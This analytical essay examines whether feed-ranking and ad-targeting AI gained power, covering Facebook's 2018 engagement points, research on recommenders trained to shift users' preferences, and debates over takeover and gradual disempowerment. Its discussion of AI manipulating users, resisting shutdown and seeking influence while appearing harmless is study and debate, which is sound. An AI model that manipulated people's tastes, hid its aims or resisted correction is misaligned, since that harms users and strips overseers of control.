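In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to each other, and said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling, staff never fully worked out why, and they feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

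Facebook measured success with a points system. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or message earned 30. Multipliers depended on how the two people were connected. Ten people arguing under a post could therefore count for as much as 300 likes. According to the television station KVIA, Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries to help set the weights. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but Facebook still gave some types 30 times as many points as others.

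The change did what managers wanted. People spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but comments fell more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using the service each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had his own reasons to object. But Facebook's data scientists also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage, and that false and violent material was unusually common among reshares.

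Facebook researchers heard much the same from parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but these got the most engagement and "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

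These are the parties' own explanations, and it is more comfortable for them to blame an algorithm than to admit they made a choice. The statistical evidence is weaker. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found a shift in the Republicans' favour towards the end of 2018, although Democratic groups posted more often. The researchers couldn't identify the cause of the shift, which came almost a year after the algorithm change was announced.

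Staff proposed several fixes. In April 2019, a data scientist suggested showing people fewer reshared posts whose original author they neither know nor follow. Other staff then focused on the ranking boost for posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, also mentions the change to emoji points.

| When | Change | What Facebook did |
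|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Reduce the boost for civic and health posts | Adopted it, after early tests found less false content |
| April 2020 | Extend this to other kinds of post | Zuckerberg was open to a test, but not to a launch that cost much engagement |
| By September 2020 | Cut reaction emojis from five points to between zero and two | Adopted it |
| August 2021 | Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Began expanding tests, after criticism over the attack on the Capitol |

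Nobody at Facebook seems to have chosen to make politics angrier in January 2018. By April 2020, though, Zuckerberg had heard about the problem and a possible remedy, and he put engagement first. He therefore chose to let the problem continue, even if he never wanted it.

The system also probably did not pursue outrage in any useful sense. Its formula gave points for comments, and angry posts happened to attract them. A system pursuing outrage would probably have found another way to spread angry posts after staff reduced the boost, but there is no sign that this one did.

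Users hadn't chosen this kind of feed either, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter in February 2023. They asked 806 users about the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Users said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, and the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site.

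Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It showed about as much hostility towards the other side as the engagement ranking did. With millions of tweets to choose from, ranking by what users say they want might turn up some civil tweets from opponents, but it may make a feed more one-sided.

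### How a feed could gain by changing its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests a more worrying way that a system could produce outcomes nobody chose. He argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by changing people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he writes, so the algorithm would push users towards the extremes. In *Algorithms That Change Us*, Murray quotes Russell's remark that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, calls Russell's claim bold and asks what supports it.

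Much depends on how engineers train the system. A one-step predictor estimates how a user will respond to this showing of an item, and its training ignores everything that happens later. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, can instead train a system to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r is the engagement at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts. If γ is 0, only the first step matters.

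Suppose a cooking video has a 10% chance of a click and doesn't change the viewer's tastes. A conspiracy video has only a 6% chance, but it changes her tastes so that each later one has a 15% chance. Over ten showings, a one-step predictor always picks cooking and gets one click on average. A system trained with γ at 1 would learn to show the conspiracy videos, which get an average of 0.06 + 9 × 0.15 = 1.41 clicks, even if nobody programmed it to change her tastes.

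Russell's argument therefore works for long-run training, but not for a system that maximises the chance of the next click. Such a system can still change people by accident. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that common methods, including matrix factorisation, assume that preferences never change, and it treats the methods' influence on those preferences as a side effect.

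Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a system trained only for immediate reward can start to behave like one trained for long-run reward, even if its objective stays the same. In one test, a program chose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Always cooperating earned an average of 0 points a round, and always defecting earned −0.5. A program trained only on the current round should still defect, and with ordinary training it did.

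Krueger and colleagues then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. A program that cooperated in one round scored better in the next, so the copying tended to preserve cooperative programs.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site, where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Recommenders trained with the copying method became accurate sooner, but they also changed their users' interests faster and by more. The mix of users changed faster too, typically narrowing to a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built the changes in interest into the site,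 the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers change, but it does show that selecting the better-performing recommenders can make such changes larger.

Companies do something similar when they test new versions of a feed on random groups of users and keep the versions that bring people back. They would be more likely to keep a version that happened to make people's tastes easier to satisfy. This selection is probably much weaker than in the toy experiment, because a company's test takes weeks, while the recommenders on the toy site copied winners every ten steps.

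In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared one-step and long-run training. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes the feed seemed likely to satisfy, and users with certain tastes clicked more predictably. The last column of the table shows how the same recommendations score when judged by users' initial tastes.

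| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Long-run training raised engagement by 31%, but users would have found the recommendations worthless by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss a company would notice. The one-step system also changed users' tastes, though less than long-run training did.

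Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a system optimising for the long run would gain from changing people, and they note that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence happens in practice. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) has the same limitation, because the users its recommender learned to polarise were simulated.

Companies report using both kinds of training. X's feed and Meta's ad system rely mostly on one-step predictors. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube, Meta and others on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and say it brought significant gains in practice. The Meta paper they cite describes a general toolkit, and its main examples concern notifications rather than the feed. It is hard to tell how many of the recommendations people see today come from long-run training.

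### Whether YouTube radicalises its viewers

YouTube is a good place to look for the effect Russell describes, because it has used long-run training and has many extreme videos to recommend. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, although many had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to such videos. In one of these studies, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded what volunteers watched and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment.

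Records of what people watched can't show what they would have watched without recommendations. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this with automated accounts that copied real people's viewing. Some accounts kept copying the person, while others switched to following YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was larger for those that had been copying heavy consumers of it.

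Muhammad Haroon and colleagues tested 100,000 automated accounts and found more cause for concern. Recommendations tended to match an account's politics, and the further an account followed them, the more often they came from conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels. The increase was largest for accounts trained on very right-wing videos. The two results are compatible, since recommendations could get worse as an account follows them and still be milder than what a committed partisan would find on his own.

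These studies are good evidence that YouTube's recommendations don't strongly push ordinary viewers toward extreme videos. They are weaker evidence about Russell's mechanism, because an automated account has no opinions to change. YouTube also began recommending fewer borderline videos in 2019, so later audits tested a system it had already corrected. Even YouTube might struggle to detect Russell's mechanism. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that predictions may improve because the system has learned more about its users or because the users have changed.

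### Money, correction and dependence

A recommender system doesn't keep any of the money it helps to earn. Meta's advertisers pay Meta, and no ranking model can hold money or buy chips. Successful models do get more resources, and Meta has greatly increased the computing power for its largest ads model. But managers made that decision because they expected it to be profitable.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system that sought influence would at first make itself useful and look harmless, because that is how to get more influence. Such a system could therefore look like an ordinary useful tool for a long time. However, he is describing systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is likewise about systems that make and carry out plans. A model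 that estimates the chance of a click does not plan or adapt its behaviour to reach goals.

Russell expects a machine with a fixed goal to try to stop people from switching it off, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). Feeds have shown nothing like this. When Facebook's engineers changed the weights, the ranking changed, and Netflix's engineers kept an old version of their system in place for 60 days without difficulty. Zuckerberg, not the ranking system, resisted correcting Facebook's feed, because he didn't want to lose engagement.

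Some of a feed's effects outlast a correction. For example, accounts that X's ranked feed led people to follow can keep appearing in a chronological feed. But such effects can continue after the system has lost any power it had, just as a bad steward's debts can burden a landlord for years after the steward has lost all his power.

The best argument that a system itself holds power is that its owner can't do without it. Facebook's staff did question whether they needed ranking. The internal documents Gizmodo published include a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" The journalist Alex Kantrowitz described a separate internal test that year, in which a researcher turned ranking off for 0.05% of users. Those users hid 50% more posts, but they also scrolled further to find something interesting and so saw more ads. Facebook earned more from them in the short run, though they might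 not have stayed for long.

Meta probably depends on ranking much more now that people mostly use Instagram to watch strangers' videos. An employee gains power from this kind of dependence because he can threaten to leave. A ranking system can't make threats or demands, and Meta can replace any particular model with another. But the engineers who know how to build these systems can exploit Meta's dependence, because a rival can hire them.

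### Whether competition leaves anyone free to choose

Even if the system has no power of its own, its owner may not have all the power. Zuckerberg may have had little choice about pursuing engagement, if a less engaging Facebook would have lost its users to a competitor. On this view, competition governs both the owner and the system.

Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A company can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because it soon sees what works, but it can't learn this way how to help him decide whether to, because the result is hard to measure. He expects that as machine learning improves, institutions will get much better at reaching easily measured goals, and that those goals will drift away from what people care about. Investors might still own companies on paper but have little influence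 over them.

Facebook's points system is a small example. The company said it wanted meaningful interaction, but it measured this largely by counting comments, and the result was arguments. Christiano expects people to keep repairing such measures until the repairs become too complicated for humans to reason about. Facebook was far from that stage, because its staff understood the problem within about a year and designed a fix that worked in early tests.

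Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, puts more weight on the process than on the measure. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend towards the same result no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. In his main story, companies automate their management because those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until people can no longer control them. The outcome is much the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

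The Spanish parties were in a similar position. A party that gave up harsh attacks would have lost attention to one that didn't, so replacing one party's staff would have changed very little. But Facebook could change the incentives for all the parties at once by changing its ranking weights. No company has similar control over the competition among Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, though governments may. The American states' settlement with Meta took that competition into account by making its strictest limits depend on what Meta's rivals accept.

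Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because these depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, leaders will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will lose out to those who don't. They treat feeds as a minor, early example. Creators already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms, and companies have used those algorithms to make content more addictive.

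Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that individual people still make most economic decisions, so their argument is mainly about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which humans gradually lose power, notes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. The economic argument also has a gap, since competition may force a company to be efficient, but its owners can still spend the profits as they wish.

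Owners have changed their feeds when they wanted to, which is the simplest argument against the systems themselves holding power. In 2018, Zuckerberg accepted that people would spend less time on Facebook. He also made emergency changes around the 2020 election, and reduced political content in 2021 before bringing it back in 2025. Some of these cases are weak evidence that owners are free to change their feeds, because the 2018 change was partly an attempt to stop users from leaving and many of the election measures were temporary.

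The small loss of user time from a calmer feed is better evidence. In the long experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, the alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook by only about 1% for someone who spends half an hour a day there. Meta is profitable enough to afford that loss for years, and its shareholders couldn't remove Zuckerberg for trying it, so he could probably have accepted a similar loss in 2020.

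Zuckerberg had much less freedom over Reels. Changing how the feed ranked friends' posts was unlikely to win back the time that Facebook was losing to TikTok, and if he had insisted on keeping strangers' videos out of the feed, Facebook might soon have had far fewer users.

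## What the case does to the optimistic argument

People who say that superhuman narrow AI hasn't brought power could mean any of three things.

1. Being better than humans at a narrow task never brings anyone power.
2. It brings power only to someone who also has other assets, such as users, data, capital and legal rights.
3. It brings power to the AI's owners and not to the AI.

Recommender systems and ad targeting refute the claim that narrow skill never brings power. They do not refute the claim about other assets, and they support the claim about owners, although that support may not extend to other kinds of AI.

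### Whether narrow skill ever brings power

One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a narrow AI capability never becomes real-world power. Meta estimated that Apple's tracking prompt cost it $10 billion in 2022 by taking away some of the data on some of its users. Even if only half of that loss came from worse prediction, that $5 billion is more than 70 times what Meta had committed to its super PACs by early 2026.

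Advertisers pay partly for a speed and scale that people can't match. That weakens one objection a defender of the "never" claim could raise, that algorithms beat friends and editors only by modest margins.

Without the word "never", the optimistic argument gives less support to the conclusion that intelligence matters little to power. We might draw that conclusion if machines had won at hundreds of tasks and nobody had ever gained power from it. But there was almost nothing to gain from winning at chess. Trading is also a narrow task, and there is a lot to gain from it. Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund company that trades on statistical predictions of prices, made its co-chief executive Robert Mercer rich enough to finance Cambridge Analytica and become one of Donald Trump's biggest donors in 2016. We can't infer from two examples how often narrow skill brings power, but they suggest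 looking at tasks where there is something to gain.

### Good predictors that stayed small

Anyone who studies only Meta and Google will tend to overrate prediction as a source of power. Suppose 20 companies predict equally well, two of them also have a billion users, and only those two become powerful. Someone who studied just those two could conclude that good prediction was enough, because they wouldn't see the 18 companies that predicted equally well and didn't become powerful.

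Criteo, one of the 18, started in Paris in 2005. It records what people look at in online shops and shows them ads for the same products on other websites. For years it mostly paid for ad space per showing and charged shops per click, so bad predictions cost it money directly. If it paid $2 for 1,000 showings and charged 50 cents a click, it needed four clicks to break even. Engineers elsewhere use its published click records to compare their models, as ByteDance's did when testing Monolith.

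Yet Criteo's revenue in 2024 was $1.93 billion, a little over 1% of Meta's, and about two-fifths of that went on costs that were mostly for ad space. Criteo had no popular service of its own, so it depended on other companies for places to show ads and for ways to recognise people. When Apple's Safari browser began restricting tracking cookies in 2017, Criteo told investors that its 2018 revenue, after paying for ad space, would be 22% lower than it would otherwise have been. Meta estimated that Apple's later change cost it about 8% of its revenue, and it could still learn from everything people did on Facebook and Instagram. Between 2017 and 2024, Meta's revenue quadrupled while Criteo's fell by about a sixth, though the two companies differed in many ways besides their data.

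The members of Gravity, a Hungarian team in the group that narrowly missed the Netflix Prize, had a similar experience. They built a company that sold recommendation software to other businesses, and Taboola bought the company in 2022. Taboola fills the boxes of suggested links on news sites and reaches hundreds of millions of people a day. But the sites own the pages, and in 2024, after paying them, Taboola kept less than 40 cents of each dollar it took in.

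AppLovin, which places ads in mobile games, fits this pattern less well. It has no social network, but it introduced a better prediction system in 2023, and its shares rose by about 700% in 2024. Prediction may have been what it lacked, since it already had data and places to show ads from running software that many game makers use to auction their ad space. It also grew rich without anything like Meta's control over what people see.

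An essay on the website of the technology publisher O'Reilly uses a story about the American retailer Target to argue for the importance of other assets. Target worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was probably pregnant and sent advertising for pregnant women to her home, which revealed the pregnancy to her parents. The essay points out that companies already had the statistics and computers to do this in the 1980s but lacked the data, because purchase records were scattered across thousands of independent shops until national chains replaced those shops. Facebook also had hundreds of millions of users before it had modern machine learning.

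So the claim about other assets holds up well, but it is reassuring only if those assets are hard to get. Facebook's network of friends took years to build and a rival couldn't just buy one, whereas the price data and capital a trading firm needs are for sale. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, accepts that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. It adds that the most powerful people get around their own limits by hiring physicists, and that computers will be able to hire people and other AIs in the same way. A system that could do this might acquire the missing assets for itself, though no ad model has done anything like that.

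### Harris, Raskin and Harari

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, treat the feed as a warning. They reason that if simple software with a badly chosen goal did this much damage, more capable software built under the same commercial pressure will do more. Raskin calls the feed a "curation AI" because it chooses what people see and hear, in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *The death of consensus reality*. The Center's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) describes social media as humanity's first contact with AI, says that "humanity lost", and calls language models the second contact. Harris called the AI behind social media "narrow misaligned AI that went rogue" in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post.

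It is fair to call Facebook's 2018 ranking change misaligned, because it rewarded comments and ended up encouraging arguments. But the system didn't go rogue, since the ranking changed whenever engineers changed its weights, and managers delayed fixing it because they didn't want to lose engagement. Experiments on feeds found much smaller effects than Harris and Raskin's phrase "humanity lost" suggests. Those experiments could not measure what feeds do to a whole society at once, so more of Harris and Raskin's claim may be true than anyone has shown.

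The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives feed algorithms a larger political role in *Nexus* (2024). His main example is Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017 after years of hateful posts on Facebook. Harari accepts that people wrote the posts and committed the violence. But he argues that the algorithms also bear some responsibility because, unlike a printing press, they select what to spread. In his account, they learned by trial and error that outrage increased engagement, then promoted it without any manager telling them to.

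That is an important difference, and Myanmar is a more plausible place for a large effect than the United States, where most of the experiments took place. For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was more or less the whole internet, and they had few other sources to check it against. However, nobody ran an experiment there, so we can't say how much of the hatred would have spread through a chronological feed. Members of the army also ran Facebook pages to spread hatred, and those pages would have had followers under any ranking.

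Even if Harari is right about the cause, it doesn't follow that the algorithm had power. A drought can start a war, but it has no power in the sense used here because it has no goals. Harari would answer that a feed does have a goal and finds its own means of reaching it. But Facebook chose that goal, engagement, and could replace it. His example is strong evidence that owners can set off harm they neither intended nor understood, but much weaker evidence that the software had escaped their control.

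### Narayanan and Kapoor, and their critics

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson about AI in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its impact depends on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on AI Snake Oil, they write that worries about catastrophe often "conflate capabilities with power". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying that power is a property of both the system and its environment, and "that environment is something that we control".

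Feeds illustrate the first half of that remark. If Meta ran Instagram's ranking model on a website with no visitors, the model would be just as capable but would change nothing. The second half depends on who "we" are. Zuckerberg mostly controls the model's environment, and a government occasionally does, but Instagram's users and Meta's ordinary shareholders don't.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue again that society has many chances to intervene, because AI does good or harm when people use it, and use spreads slowly. They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, and that better software can't remove them. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

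AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply co-written by the writer Scott Alexander, objects that this argument looks only at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Ad systems support the objection. Meta retrains its largest ads model continuously and can bring an improvement to billions of people without first persuading a hospital board or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they meant decisions in which a mistake does serious harm, and showing someone the wrong ad does almost none. But billions of small mistakes can add up to serious harm, as Facebook found when its ranking rewarded outrage, and no single decision looks important enough to make anyone slow down.

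The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the remaining error in such tasks is unavoidable. AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It says that someone who had met only the people of one village would not have predicted someone like Ronald Reagan.

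In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander mostly talks past them. He argues partly from the limits of human biology, whereas they think human ability depends mainly on people's tools, including AI, so a forecaster who gets better software becomes a better forecaster. They also deny that self-improving AI would overcome the external limits, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

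Some of the evidence on recommendations supports the optimists. The algorithm that predicted people's taste in jokes did only slightly better than their friends and relatives, which is what we would expect if that taste is mostly unpredictable. But a small gap in accuracy can be worth billions of dollars to a company that makes billions of such guesses a day, so predictions can earn a lot even if they can never be very accurate. The ad business is weak evidence about persuasion, because its models owe much of their success to finding people who were already inclined to buy.

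*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI. Every improvement in the AI then also counts as an improvement in the people, so the AI can never outperform them. The paper gives the example of chess, where teams of a human and a computer used to beat computers playing alone, until around 2013, when the human had nothing left to contribute.

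The claim that power goes to the owners would be empty in the same way if we credited the owner with whatever the system did. But for feeds and ads, the claim could have turned out false if the models had kept some of the money or resisted correction, and they did neither.

### Where the comparison with other AI breaks down

Feeds and ads are better evidence than chess about any AI that will deal with people. A chess engine changes only the position on a board, but politicians, creators and users change what they do in response to a feed.

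Recommender and ad-targeting systems had unusually good conditions. Their owners gave them an audience, a way to earn money and feedback on each prediction within seconds or days. A model could be just as superhuman at predicting which drugs will work, but trials and approval could still take years. So narrow skill probably becomes real-world power more slowly elsewhere than it did in ad targeting.

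The lack of planning matters most for anyone who wants to generalise from the claim about owners. Let H be the hypothesis that AI systems able to make long-term plans would take power from their owners, and let E be the observation that ad systems haven't. By Bayes' rule, E should change the odds on H by the factor

P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

An ad model makes no long-term plans, so we would expect it not to interfere with its owner's power whether H is true or false. The probability of seeing no interference is close to 1 in both cases, so the Bayes factor is also close to 1. Twenty years of obedient ad systems should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of what a planning system would do.

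AI Futures Project argues that ordinary computer security works partly because we can trust some things, such as spam filters, not to plot against us. Spy agencies can't assume this about their own staff, so they put great effort into making sure their agents are loyal. Facebook's feed didn't plot against its engineers either, so they could easily correct it by changing weights and restoring old versions. Those methods might not work on a system that anticipated the correction and tried to prevent it.

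Even people who prefer to call AI a normal technology see systems that can do more than recommend content. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. They found the claim misleading because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and Google hadn't released the code. But they also saw growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. That is closer to planning than anything an ad model does, although here too people chose the goal and paid for the work.

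The lack of planning also weakens the other side's use of the case. The harm that Harris and Raskin describe came from a system that optimized a crude measure without understanding it, and owners can fix such a measure once they see the damage. The case doesn't show whether an AI that understood people well would pursue anything they would object to. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a critical forum post, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison for advanced AI. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work, and the post asks what would be left for them if machines took over that too. Someone who holds this view could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about feeds and still disagree with them about advanced AI.

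### Who should find the owners' power reassuring

Feeds and ad systems have obeyed their owners, which is some comfort to people who fear a machine takeover, at least about software of this kind. People who fear concentrated human power care about who can overrule the owner. For them, obedience makes the problem worse, because the more reliably a system does what it is told, the more one person can do with it. At Meta that person is Zuckerberg, and the other shareholders can't outvote him.

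Owners still depend on people who can object. Facebook's data scientists found the problems with the 2018 ranking and proposed fixes, and the public learned about them because an employee, Frances Haugen, copied internal documents and gave them to journalists and the authorities. If AI did the work of those data scientists, Zuckerberg would have fewer colleagues to persuade and fewer who could go to the press, and giving an owner better control of the AI would not change that.

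Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss this fear. In their original essay, they list concentration of power among the risks that matter more than machine takeover if AI is a normal technology. They also worry that measures against catastrophe could concentrate power further. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, takes their view seriously but asks what follows if it is wrong. He accepts what they say about jobs, but he thinks AI's unpredictable dangers, especially in hacking and biology, justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

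Kapoor and Narayanan replied that such action tends to restrict people before any harm happens, to burden companies for what criminals might do with their products, and to bypass normal lawmaking. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for this. They also admit that their own argument about slow adoption doesn't cover attackers, who can use a new capability without reorganising a company around it.

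The two fears can therefore lead to opposite policies. Letting only a few closely supervised companies run the most capable AI would reassure many people who fear a takeover, because a government can watch five companies more easily than 5,000. It would also give those companies, and the officials who supervise them, a capability that nobody else could have. The forced sale of TikTok was a small example, because a law meant to keep the feed out of a foreign government's reach gave the American president a large say in who controlled it.
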